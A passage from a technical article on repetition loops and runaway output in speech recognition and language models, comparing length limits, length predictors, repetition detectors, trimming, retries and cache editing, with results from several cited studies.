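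A duration-based limit is also loosest for long clips, and *Moonshine* (2024) reports a notable increase in hallucination errors on clips longer than those in the training data. The longest clips in that test lasted 55 seconds, and the limit would allow 357 tokens for each.

Whisper has a fixed limit but applies it to each 30-second window separately. According to its *decoding options* documentation, the default is half the model's text context. That context is 448 tokens, so each window can produce up to 224 tokens, or about 7.5 per second. This is close to Moonshine's rate if someone talks throughout the window, but far too high if they say only three words.

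Soniox's *Limitations* page describes an audio model that accepts recordings of up to 45 minutes and can write up to 16,384 tokens. That limit allows about six tokens per second of audio for the longest recording and about 273 for a one-minute recording.

### Fixed limits in practice

A fixed limit can easily be too low. In the change request *Add the "max_length" parameter to the Generation configuration*, a user of Meta's M2M100 translation models reports that the version with 12 billion parameters scored only 15.52 on German-to-English translation, while the version with 1.2 billion scored 31.786. The scores are on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The larger model's settings had left the limit at the default of 20 tokens, too short for many sentences.

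Setting the limit too high can make a model look broken. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, tested the small version of Whisper on Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles. The clips lasted 2.4 seconds on average, and each had an output limit of 200 tokens. The character error rate, which is like the word error rate (WER) but counts characters, was 103.57%. It fell to 77.57% after Muller and Roberts scaled the limit to each clip's duration, switched from greedy decoding to beam search, and stopped the model from repeating any run of three tokens. For one of the six speakers, it fell from 308% to 135%. On a second dataset, which consisted of single English words, the WER fell from 250.80% to 118.78%.

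Muller and Roberts changed all the settings at once, so their results don't show how much the new limit contributed. The versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on the Mandarin speech improved by less than five percentage points under the new settings, because those versions had seldom looped under the old ones. The old settings had therefore exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning by more than 20 points.

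A lower fixed limit would have cut off the transcripts of long clips, since the longest Mandarin clip lasted 18.3 seconds. At Moonshine's rate, the limit would be 15 tokens for the average clip and 118 for the longest.

A loop can also use up a high token limit without producing an answer. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit pasted text. They made 1,500 calls to one of them, MiniMax M2.5, at a temperature of zero. In 27 of these calls, the model repeated a single paragraph in its reasoning until it reached the provider's ceiling, which was 32,768 tokens for some calls and 65,536 for others. Those calls returned no text and the finish reason "length". Together they must have used between 0.9 and 1.8 million tokens.

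The failures clustered on particular tasks, and one code-editing task caused loops with every prompt layout the researchers tried. When they repeated the 27 calls at a temperature of 1.0, which MiniMax recommends, 25 finished. The researchers tried the other two three more times each, and both looped every time.

In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the same finish reason because its limit was too low. In 122 of its 1,800 cases, at least one attempt reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, but every case finished normally after retries with higher limits. The 4,096-token limit would have stopped MiniMax's loops 8 to 16 times sooner, but it cut off Gemini answers that only needed more tokens.

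A ratio limit wouldn't have solved MiniMax's problem either. An edited paragraph is usually about as long as the original, so the prompt's length is a good guide to the answer's. But the loops occurred in the reasoning, which can be far longer than the prompt or the answer.

### Cutting at a predicted length

The fullest test of a predicted limit is by Keung, Niu and colleagues at Amazon, in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances* (2020). They trained an autoregressive speech model on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read mostly by Americans. They then gave it 39,323 snippets of British conversation, recorded by volunteers on portable recorders in the early 1990s with plenty of background noise. Each snippet contained five to 15 words and lasted at most 15 seconds.

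The model produced 200 characters or more for 170 snippets, and over 500 characters for some five-second recordings. The software already had a fixed limit of 150 tokens, which stopped the longest outputs at about 750 characters.

An older kind of recogniser, trained on the same audiobooks, produced no such transcripts. It was slightly less accurate on audiobooks, with a WER of 5.5% compared with 4.7%, so general inaccuracy can't explain the newer model's loops. The older design works through the audio one short frame at a time and stops after the last frame. The newer model's attention can move to any part of the recording before each token, including parts it has already covered. In one 13-second clip, the attention kept returning to the same stretch near the end while the model wrote "HU" over and over.

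Two other models produced overlong transcripts, though less often. A transformer from the ESPnet toolkit did so for 95 snippets, even though its WER on audiobooks was only 2.7%. The third model, trained with CTC, a method that assigns a symbol or a blank to each frame, did so for 34.

Keung and colleagues first tried changing the decoder's settings. Keeping anywhere from one to 16 partial texts in beam search made no difference to the loops. The setting that did matter was length normalisation. Each extra token lowers the total probability of a text, so beam search tends to favour short texts. To compensate, the decoder divides the logarithm of each text's probability by:

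[(K + length) / (K + 1)]^α

Keung and colleagues had set K to 5 and α to 1. Setting α to 0, which switches the correction off, left only 11 of the 170 transcripts overlong but raised the word error rate on audiobooks from 4.7% to 6.7%.

They then trained a second network to predict the number of tokens from the sound alone. The network gives each frame a score of zero or more, and the sum of these scores, Λ, is the expected length. Training makes the true token counts as probable as possible under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts:

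P(N = n) = Λ^n × e^(−Λ) / n!

The predicted length is Λ rounded to the nearest whole number. On audiobooks, it was off by 2.7 tokens on average. Keung and colleagues limited every transcript to a multiple of the predicted length. For example, if the prediction was 10 tokens and the multiple was 1.1, the transcript could have at most 11 tokens.

| Cut at | Still 200 characters or more (of 170) | WER, audiobooks | WER, conversation |
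|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 170 | 4.7% | 38.3% |
| 1.3 × prediction | 10 | 4.7% | 38.4% |
| 1.2 × prediction | 7 | 5.6% | 39.1% |
| 1.1 × prediction | 7 | 7.4% | 42.9% |
| 1.0 × prediction | 4 | 11.4% | 51.2% |

Cutting transcripts at 1.3 times the predicted length shortened almost all the runaway ones and did no measurable harm on audiobooks. Cutting at exactly the predicted length more than doubled the WER, because the prediction was too low for many ordinary sentences, which lost their last words.

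This is good evidence that a cut with enough margin is safe, but it doesn't show that the cut repairs anything. The conversation column covers 1,607 snippets that Keung and colleagues selected because the model had a WER below 50% on each, which excludes the loops. An overlong transcript counts as fixed once it falls below 200 characters, whatever it contains. In the 13-second clip, the speaker said seven words and the model wrote "FISHIN" followed by a string of "HM" and "HU", so no cut could have recovered any of the seven.

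### What a cut does to the error rate

Suppose someone says ten words. The model transcribes the first six correctly and then repeats an unrelated word until the transcript is 150 words long. The table shows the errors with and without cutting the transcript short.

| Transcript | Correct | Wrong | Added | Missing | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut, 150 words | 6 | 4 | 140 | 0 | 1,440% |
| Cut at 13 words | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
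| Cut at 10 words | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Cut at 6 words | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40% |

Cutting the transcript at 13 words, 1.3 times the correct length, reduces the WER from 1,440% to 70%. But the transcript still has the same six correct words, and even a perfect cut can't get the WER below 40%, because the model never transcribed the last four words.

Cutting the output can also hide a loop in an average. If 99 other recordings of the same length have a WER of 5%, the average WER is 19.4% without the cut and 5.7% with it. The second figure looks almost normal, but the user has gained only a shorter transcript. Some of the improvement that Muller and Roberts measured probably comes from this effect.

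A tight limit saves computation if the software applies it during decoding. Whether the result is acceptable depends on whether the input's length bounds the output's, how accurate the estimate is, whether the text left after the cut is usable, and whether the next stage receives a signal that the text was cut.

### Where input length is a poor guide

Limiting output by input length works best for speech recognition, because people can only talk so fast. If an English word takes 1.3 tokens on average, Moonshine's limit of 6.5 tokens per second allows 300 words per minute, about twice the normal speaking rate. An auctioneer or a sped-up recording could exceed that. The limit is also much tighter in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more tokens. At three tokens per word, it would allow only 130 words per minute, which is slower than many people talk.

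In translation, the right ratio depends on the languages and the tokenizer. If a Chinese sentence takes 10 tokens and its English translation takes 25, a limit of twice the source length would cut the English off at 20 tokens. In the other direction, the same rule would allow 50 tokens for a translation that needs 10. Developers therefore need a separate ratio for each pair of languages, or a single ratio high enough for every pair. The constant b helps keep the limit from cutting off translations of very short inputs, such as an abbreviation that becomes several words in the other language.

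In open-ended chat, the length of the prompt has little to do with the length of a good reply. A one-sentence summary of a 50-page report is much shorter than its prompt, and a short story is much longer. Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) still used a ratio limit for chat in *AudioChatLlama*. To train a version of Llama that responds to speech, they gave Llama-2-chat transcripts of audiobook snippets and limited each reply to four times the length of its prompt. The limit applied only to these training replies, not to the finished speech model.

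Fathullah and colleagues report that the model's verbosity often made its replies much longer than the prompts. Under their rule, a six-token question such as "Why is the sky blue?" would get at most 24 tokens, barely a sentence. One of the replies they print ends with the note "Terminated early", but it has only 30 words for a 19-word prompt, so they may have shortened it to fit the table.

Setting a limit based on input length is even harder for reasoning tasks. In Chen's mathematics experiment, Llama's median answer was about 463 tokens long, and a few correct answers from the reasoning models exceeded 32,768 tokens. For a problem that takes 80 tokens to state, a limit of four times the prompt length would cut off the typical Llama answer. To allow the longest correct answers, the ratio would have to be more than 400, and a loop could then run almost as long as under the fixed limit.

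### How accurate the estimate has to be

A percentage margin protects short outputs less. If lengths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected length Λ, so a 30% margin equals 0.3 × √Λ standard deviations. This is three standard deviations when the expected length is 100 tokens, but only about 0.7 when it is five. Adding a constant, as in the a × n + b rule, would also help with this.

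The unfamiliar input that makes the main model loop may also make the predictor less accurate. Keung and colleagues trained their predictor only on audiobooks and reported its average error only for audiobooks. Four transcripts were still longer than 200 characters when output was cut off at the predicted length. Their longest transcripts had about five characters per token, so the predictor must have predicted roughly 40 tokens or more for snippets that supposedly contained at most 15 words. Some of these cases may be due to faults in the collection, since Keung and colleagues found that the collection's transcripts often didn't match the audio.

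*Learning to Count Words in Fluent Speech Enables Online Speech Recognition* (Sterpu, Saam and Harte, 2020) describes Taris, a system that uses an estimate of the word count to decide when to stop. Taris gives each frame of audio a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes the sum of these numbers towards the number of words spoken. The system has no end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the decoder stops when the number of words it has written reaches the sum.

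Taris has no end-of-sequence token because speech collections often cut recordings mid-sentence, so a model can't learn from the words where a recording will end. In experiments, the token seemed to become likely mainly as the decoder's attention reached the last frames of audio, which a live system doesn't have yet. The mean squared error of the estimated word count was below one in clean speech, but Taris adds no margin to the estimate, so an estimate that is one word too low loses a word. A loop would also continue until the output reached the estimated count.

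### Predicting length before decoding

The case for predicting length is stronger for diffusion language models. They start with a row of blank positions and fill in those with the most confident predictions first, instead of writing from left to right. They therefore need a way to determine how many blanks to fill.

Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition*, built a diffusion language model for lip reading. They first trained it on transcripts that ended with an EOS token, leaving out the empty positions that would normally follow. With the correct length, this version had a WER of 17.8%, so it could evidently read lips quite well. When it had to work out the length itself in a row of 32 positions, the WER was 275.0%. A second stage of training, which included the empty positions, reduced that to 20.5%.

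To improve on this, Yeo and colleagues added a small network that predicts the transcript's length from the video. The model then writes seven candidates, one at the predicted length and the others up to three tokens shorter or longer. Each has its EOS token fixed in place from the start. The system chooses the candidate with the highest score:

score(k) = [sum of log c(i) over all k tokens] + λ × log p(k) − β × s(k)

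Here c(i) is the model's confidence in token i, p(k) is the predicted probability that the transcript has k tokens, and s(k) is the number of steps the model took to fill the row. The constants λ and β control how much the last two terms count.

| How the system gets the length | WER, TED talks | WER, BBC programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct length supplied | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| Predicted length, seven candidates | 19.4% | 16.8% |
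| No length guidance | 20.5% | 17.7% |

Predicting the length closed 30% to 40% of the gap between decoding with no guidance and decoding with the correct length, but decoding took about six times as long. Much of the gain came from the penalty on slow candidates. Without it, the WER on TED talks was 20.2%, only slightly lower than with no guidance.

The predictor got the length exactly right for about 44% of the TED talk clips and was within three tokens for more than 99%. On WildVSR, a set of less familiar videos, those figures fell to 19% and 85%, so for about 15% of these videos, none of the seven candidates had the correct length.

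Yeo and colleagues also describe diffusion systems that adjust the output length during generation. Some can insert or delete positions, and others use the model's confidence in the EOS token to decide whether the sequence is long enough.

A diffusion model with a fixed end position can fit a complete sentence into the available space. An ordinary autoregressive model generates each token without information about how many remain, so forcing it to stop at the predicted length cuts off the text.

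### Text after the loop

Cutting off the output during a loop loses any useful text that would have followed. On the project's issue page, andypotato described a case in which Qwen3-ASR resumed its transcript after 2,000 copies of "I think". The model covers 52 languages and dialects, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026).

The effect of a duration-based limit on this transcript would depend on the recording's length, which andypotato doesn't give. At three tokens per copy, the loop's 2,000 copies used about 6,000 tokens. Suppose the limit is Moonshine's 6.5 tokens per second and normal speech uses half of that. A ten-minute recording would have a limit of 3,900 tokens, so the output would end inside the loop and the user would lose everything after it. A one-hour recording would have a limit of 23,400 tokens. The speech and the loop together would need only about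 17,700, so all 2,000 copies would remain.

Splitting the recording into short pieces and limiting each one would work better in both cases. With 30-second pieces, a loop could produce at most 195 tokens before the model moved on. The software would have to keep the repeated text out of the context for the next piece, whereas Whisper's software includes it by default. Another option is to detect and remove the repeated text, which would keep the text before and after it.

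Sometimes it is better to discard the whole output. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition via Local Prior Matching*, trained a speech model on its own candidate transcripts of unlabelled recordings. They kept a candidate only if its length was close to an estimate N:

r(low) × N ≤ length ≤ r(high) × N

They mention average speaking rate and syllable counts as possible ways to get N, but they used the length of the best transcript from their initial model. The lower bound mattered more because the language model that scored the candidates tended to give short ones higher scores, even when they stopped too early. Training on those transcripts would teach the speech model to stop even earlier.

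A looping transcript would fail this length check because it is too long. If the software first cut the transcript to a plausible length, it could pass, and the wrong words would go into the training data. The check should therefore come before any cut.

### Passing on the fact of the cut

A cut transcript can be harder to recognise as faulty than a loop, where the repetition is obvious. If a fast speaker says "You can delete the old files on Friday" and the limit removes the last two words, the result is still a complete sentence, so a person or program that receives it has no sign that anything is missing.

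The software can prevent this by reporting that the output was cut off. Soniox returns the finish reason "length" when its audio model runs out of context or the output reaches the developer's limit. Panthi and colleagues used this kind of information in their scoring program, which rejected any output that had reached the limit so that an incomplete edit couldn't count as a success or a failure.

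The sample code from Useful Sensors strips out the special tokens and prints only the transcript, so a transcript that ended with an EOS token looks the same as one that hit the limit. A developer could check for the EOS token before removing it and attach a warning if it is missing.

The method that Keung and colleagues used shortens the transcript after decoding has finished, so it needs its own warning. A finish reason would describe how decoding ended, not whether the software later removed text. Cutting the transcript at that stage also doesn't save any decoding time.

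Without a warning, users have to guess why output stopped early. On the Qwen3-ASR page at Hugging Face, one user asks why a two-minute recording produced only 20-odd seconds of output. A low limit could cause this, but so could a premature EOS token, in which case raising the limit wouldn't help.

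## Detecting repetition, then stopping, trimming or retrying

A length limit applies regardless of what the text contains. Software can instead check the output for repetition and respond when it finds some. This requires a rule for recognising a loop and a choice of response, and either can be wrong.

### Recognising a loop

Suppose a speech model gets stuck near the end of a sentence, writes "The train leaves at noon at noon at noon at noon", and keeps repeating "at noon".

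The simplest detector counts consecutive copies. After each new token, it compares the last token with the one before it, the last two tokens with the two before them, and so on up to a maximum length. If each word is one token, the detector finds a match when the second "at noon" is complete, then counts how many times the pair occurs in a row. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used this kind of count to clean machine-translated training data, removing any text with 30 identical tokens in a row or 15 consecutive copies of a phrase of two to five tokens. By that standard, the example becomes a loop after 33 words.

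Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, used a different test to stop reasoning models from repeating themselves. Their software ends generation if the newest block of text, which has a fixed size, appears anywhere earlier in the output. With a block of eight characters, it would stop the example at the second "at noon". With 16, it would stop at the fourth, when the last two copies match the first two. The copies needn't be consecutive, so the rule also catches a model that repeats an old paragraph after writing something else. But it would also stop a model that correctly quotes an equation it derived earlier. Ye and colleagues don't give their block size or say how often the rule stopped a response that wasn't looping.

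Compression avoids the choice of a phrase length. Programs such as zlib shorten a text by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks a great deal. OpenAI's Whisper software calculates:

compression ratio = size of the text / size after compression

By default, it rejects the transcript of a 30-second window if the ratio exceeds 2.4. With four copies of "at noon", the example has 48 characters, which zlib compresses to 34 bytes, a ratio of 1.4. Each further copy adds eight characters but almost nothing to the compressed size, so the ratio passes 2.4 at the ninth copy. Text without loops also compresses better as it gets longer, so a threshold for short transcripts would be too strict for long documents. Gurgurov and colleagues used a threshold of 18 and applied it only to texts of at least 200 tokens.

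Reasoning models often repeat an argument in slightly different words, which exact matching can miss. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore detected repetition from the model's hidden states. They collected 1,000 pieces of reasoning from each model and split them into paragraphs. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that represent its meaning, to find paragraphs that were nearly identical to earlier ones. This comparison would be too slow to run during generation, so they used it only to mark where repetition took hold in each text. Finally, they trained a linear classifier to tell paragraphs before that point from those after it, using only the model's hidden state at the blank line that ends each paragraph. Running the classifier adds at most 0.4% to generation time.

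For DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier correctly labeled about 88% to 94% of paragraphs in seven of eight tests, and about 78% in the other. It responds to accumulated repetition rather than to a single repeat. On one arithmetic problem, the model kept returning to the same wrong sum. Its 209th and 255th paragraphs were almost word for word the same, but the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was near zero at the 209th and still below 0.0001 at the 255th. The score had reached 1 by the 430th paragraph.

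Xie and colleagues showed that the models' hidden states contain information about repetition. They call the models "self-aware" of their loops, but the result doesn't establish that, since the models went on looping anyway.

### Stopping at once

Ending generation as soon as the detector flags repetition saves the most computation, but the user loses whatever would have come next. Xie and colleagues measured this loss on the same 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

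| Test | No cut | Cut at the detected loop | Cut, then continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| MATH-500 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 29.2 | 37.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 42.9 | 43.4 |

Cutting these responses short lowered accuracy because many would have recovered and reached the right answer. On the AIME problems, only 14% of the paragraphs after the point where repetition seemed to start were repeats. The figure was 82% with greedy decoding, which has no randomness, so an alarm is much better evidence of a permanent loop in that setting.

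After the cut, the software added the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and let the model write up to 4,000 more tokens, or 8,000 for AIME. With greedy decoding, this reduced the average response on the science questions from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, the reduction was only 14%. Some responses looped again after the restart and stopped only at the new token limit.

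### Trimming the copies

For a finished transcript, the software can keep one copy of the repeated phrase. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, did this after a language model had corrected transcripts of people with dysarthria. Their algorithm lists every phrase that occurs at least twice in a row and selects the one with the highest value of:

coverage = number of consecutive copies × length of the phrase

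In the train example, "at noon" has two words and occurs four times, so its coverage is 8. "At noon at noon" has four words and occurs twice, which also gives 8. The algorithm breaks ties by choosing the phrase that starts earliest, then the shortest, so it selects "at noon". It keeps everything up to the end of the first copy and deletes the rest, which leaves "The train leaves at noon". If the model had stopped repeating and added "from platform four", the algorithm would have deleted that too.

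López, Kesiraju and Luque (2026), in *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition*, kept the text after the loop. Their software first shortens words of more than 15 characters that repeat internally. It next reduces consecutive copies of a word to one, then does the same for phrases.

The tests used Voxtral-Mini, an open speech model, and five adapted versions of it. One of these, the speaker-conditioned version, adjusts the model's encoder to the speaker's voice without changing the model's own weights. TORGO contains English speech from people with cerebral palsy, and NeuroVoz contains Spanish speech from people with Parkinson's disease. Both also include healthy speakers. The figures are word error rates (WER).

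| Version | TORGO before | TORGO after | NeuroVoz before | NeuroVoz after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.15% | 22.09% | 6.75% | 6.87% |
| All weights trained | 10.97% | 10.90% | 4.32% | 4.26% |
| Small added weights, whole model | 12.71% | 12.69% | 4.07% | 4.13% |
| Encoder and connector trained | 19.99% | 14.12% | 4.86% | 4.80% |
| Small added weights, encoder and connector | 18.94% | 16.94% | 5.84% | 5.71% |
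| Speaker-conditioned | 23.24% | 16.36% | 6.57% | 6.63% |

Trimming helped most in the versions that left the decoder unchanged, and had little effect on the two that also trained it. Before trimming, the speaker-conditioned version was less than two points better than the original on TORGO, so most of its apparent gain there came from deleting repeated text. On NeuroVoz, trimming slightly raised the error rate in three of the six rows, probably because it deleted some words that speakers really had repeated.

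The gains were larger in *S-DiverSe* (López, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same three steps to 3.2 hours of YouTube recordings of Spanish speech from people with motor neurone disease (ALS), Parkinson's disease or the effects of a stroke. The WER fell from 40.43% to 23.73% for Voxtral-Mini and from 36.43% to 22.01% for Whisper large-v3. Fine-tuning all of Whisper's weights on TORGO and NeuroVoz made it far worse on these recordings. Its WER was 125.68% even after trimming, so many of its errors must have been something other than exact repetition.

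Like a length cut, trimming can lower the error rate without recovering any of the missing words.

### Generating again

A retry can recover missing words, provided that something changes. With greedy decoding, an identical request will normally produce an identical loop.

Whisper's software first decodes each window at a temperature of zero. If the compression ratio is too high or the model's average confidence is too low, it retries at higher temperatures, in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0. It accepts the first transcript that passes, or keeps the last one if none does. If the final temperature is above 0.5, it doesn't give that window's text to the next window as context, which helps stop errors from spreading. The check runs only after a window is complete, so a window that loops at every temperature can generate 1,344 tokens, six times the 224-token limit.

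These retries don't remove every loop. Barański and colleagues still found some with the default safeguards on. A retry may also replace a loop with an invented sentence, which passes the test because it compresses like normal text.

In *LEMAS*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) change other settings between attempts. Their LEMAS-Edit model replaces words in a recording by generating new audio tokens. The software measures the speaker's rate in the original recording and uses it to cap the length of the new audio. If an internal check flags a fault, or the audio is less than half the expected length, the software tries again. For example, if the original has 20 frames of audio per text token, ten new text tokens should take about 200 frames, and fewer than 100 would trigger another attempt. Each retry replaces a slightly longer stretch of the recording and penalises repeated tokens more heavily,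 until the result passes or the attempts run out. The minimum length is useful because a repetition detector would accept an output that stopped after one word.

### Removing the loop from memory

Retrying from the beginning discards good text along with bad. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead edits what the model can attend to and lets it continue. As a transformer writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in the KV cache, which its attention heads read at every step. In a loop, copies of the same passage fill the recent part of the cache, and some heads concentrate on them.

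LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- fewer than 20% of the tokens are different from one another
- the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, equivalent to a Whisper ratio above 8.3
- the model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for several tokens in a row

LoopGuard acts only if at least two of these are present and a further test confirms that the output has stalled or its ending repeats. It then removes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, so that the model doesn't lose the start of its instructions, as well as an evenly spaced sample of the older text and a little of the recent text. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text. It edits only the cache, so the repeated text remains in the output unless other software trims it.

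Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this on LoopBench, their collection of long prompts designed to cause loops, which is unrelated to the LoopBench that Duan and colleagues built. The model must either extract data from news articles in a strict format or draft, correct and expand a text, then repeat the process. They used greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens.

| Task | Model | Loops, ordinary cache | Loops, LoopGuard | Average length, ordinary cache | Average length, LoopGuard |
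|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Data extraction | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Repeated revision | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Repeated revision | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

These results probably overstate how well the method works. An output counted as a loop only if it reached 2,480 tokens, so a response that repeated itself but ended sooner didn't count. The benchmark also used the same thresholds for variety and compression as LoopGuard. And the loop rates don't measure whether the extracted data were correct. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored slightly higher than an ordinary cache (53.61 compared with 50.49), so the editing doesn't seem to damage normal work.

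LoopGuard usually had to intervene three to five times per response, which suggests that removing the copies often leaves their cause in place. Deleting an agent's failed calls had the same weakness in Gumaan's tests.

### Three loops in production

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, describe a system that explains the code of banking software. A run that normally took 28 minutes could take as long as 160, because the model kept getting stuck in one of three ways:

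- When it listed business rules, it went through the same few conditions again and again under new numbers.
- When it listed the functions that a piece of code calls, it wrote one function's name over and over, with an occasional new name in between.
- When it wrote the code for a flowchart, it closed the open conditions correctly and then kept adding "endif".

The paper leaves building a detector to future work. Beam search with five partial texts and early stopping worked on all three patterns. Early stopping ends the search once it has five finished texts, so a looping candidate can't hold up the others.

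| Decoding | Runs with repetition | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17 of 22 | 91.9 minutes |
| Beam search without early stopping | 6 of 10 | 73.5 minutes |
| Beam search with early stopping | 0 of 20 | 27.8 minutes |

This result is striking, but it comes from one model on one kind of task, and the cache needs about five times as much memory. Beam search did not reduce the loops that Keung and colleagues studied, and it didn't help in Barański and colleagues' study either.

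A presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, eliminated the repeated business rules (from 9 of 30 cases to none) but failed on the other two patterns. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced repetition to 0–2% on all three patterns. The 2% figure is odd because one of the 25 test cases would be 4%.

The list of functions shows how much the trimming method matters. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the model had found four of the six correct functions and kept repeating the second one on its list. Zheng's algorithm would cut the list after the first copy of that name and keep only two functions. Reducing each run of copies to one, as López and colleagues do, would keep all four.

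### Repetition that belongs in the output

If someone says "no, no, no", the trimming rule that López and colleagues used keeps only one "no", which gives an error rate of 67%. Whisper's compression test could also reject a correct transcript of a long chant. Zolkepli's clips of repeated sounds and words would be a good test for such rules. López and colleagues used an easier test, because they left out the TORGO and NeuroVoz recordings of people repeating syllables as fast as they can.

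Tables, logs and code can also contain legitimate repetition. A column may contain 50 zeros, and a server may record the same error all night. A correct flowchart with five nested conditions ends with five "endif" lines. A detector that looks only for repeated text can't determine whether a sixth is a fault, but a program that counts the open conditions could.

Whether a detector allows repetition that the user requested depends on its threshold. If a user asks for a word ten times, the limit of 30 identical tokens lets the answer through, provided the word is a single token. A rule that collapses every repeated word would wrongly reduce the answer to one copy.

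The best way to measure a detector's false alarm rate is to run it on text known to be sound. Gurgurov and colleagues ran all their filters on the English originals as well as the translations, and 97.2% of the originals passed, compared with about 77% of the translations. Even if every rejected original was sound, the filters' combined false alarm rate on this material was at most 2.8%. Logs or transcripts of disordered speech would need a separate test.

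### Loops that change as they go

Small changes can hide a loop from exact matching. In Gemma 4's "Volans" loop, no two lines were identical because the numbers kept rising. The business rules in the production study also had new numbers each time. A check like Ye's would catch them if its block was shorter than one business rule, but a block that short could also raise a false alarm when two valid rules share an error message. Compression works better here because a changed number barely affects the compressed size.

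Generated code can repeat its structure while changing most of its content. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama writes one "elif" branch after another, each with a different condition. The probability of another "elif" rises with every branch, as in an ordinary repetition loop. A detector that counts identical branches would miss this because each condition is different.

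Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats its meaning in varied words. The classifier that Xie and colleagues trained can catch some of this, including attempts to solve a problem by endlessly trying one number after another. But trying every case is sometimes the right method, and the classifier cannot check whether the next case would have been the answer.

### Detection compared with a length limit

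Suppose the correct transcript of a ten-second message is 30 tokens long. The model gets the first 20 right and then repeats a wrong two-token phrase.

| Control | Tokens generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 224 tokens | 224 | 20 correct tokens, 204 surplus |
| Limit of 6.5 tokens per second | 65 | 20 correct tokens, 45 surplus |
| Stop at 15 copies and keep one | 50 | 20 correct tokens, 2 surplus |
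| Compression check after 224 tokens, then a successful retry | 254 | All 30 tokens |

For a message this short, the detector saves few tokens compared with a duration-based limit. For a ten-minute recording, that limit would be 3,900 tokens, while the detector would still stop the loop after 30 tokens of repetition. Only a successful retry recovers the last ten tokens.

A length limit wrongly cuts off people who talk fast, while a repetition detector wrongly cuts off people who repeat themselves. A length limit would eventually stop output that runs on without repeating, such as the unrelated documents that Baidu's faulty model added to its answers, but a repetition detector would miss it.

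### What serving software offers

Recent versions of vLLM can optionally check for a pattern that repeats consecutively. The developer sets the maximum pattern length and the number of copies that should end the response. Hugging Face's library accepts custom stopping rules, which is how Ye and colleagues added theirs. It also supports Whisper's compression test and retries, which a developer who runs Whisper in vLLM may have to add.

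With a closed model, a developer can usually run a text-based detector on the output as it arrives and cancel the request if the output starts repeating. Word Salad Chopper and LoopGuard need access to the model's hidden states or cache, so only the company that runs the model can use them.

Wang and colleagues' beam search settings may not work in a current system. Newer versions of vLLM handle beam search separately from ordinary sampling and no longer have the early-stopping setting. Even in the version Wang and colleagues used, the settings had no effect at first because FastChat, which passed requests to vLLM, wasn't forwarding these values correctly. They recommend logging the values the model server receives.

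## What nucleus sampling does to a repetition loop

Nucleus sampling (top-p) is a common defence against repetition loops. It acts as the software picks each token, whereas detectors respond after the model has written the repetition. Nucleus sampling makes a model far less likely to enter a loop than greedy decoding does, but if a loop starts anyway, it can exclude every token that would end the loop.

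### Why nucleus sampling drops unlikely tokens

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. It then rescales the probabilities in this set, the nucleus, so that they add up to 1:

P'(v) = P(v) / [sum of P over the nucleus], if v is in the nucleus

P'(v) = 0 otherwise

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the nucleus for p = 0.9 has a total probability of 0.92, so rescaling raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.48.

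Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in 2019 because greedy decoding and beam search produced repetitive text, while pure sampling produced incoherent text. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get too much probability. If the tail holds 10% of the probability, pure sampling picks an implausible token about one time in ten. One continuation it produced for a news story about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda".

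The comparison used 5,000 continuations of web documents, each written by GPT-2 Large and up to 200 tokens long. A text counted as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. The perplexity column shows how unpredictable each kind of text was to the model.

| Decoding | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
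| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
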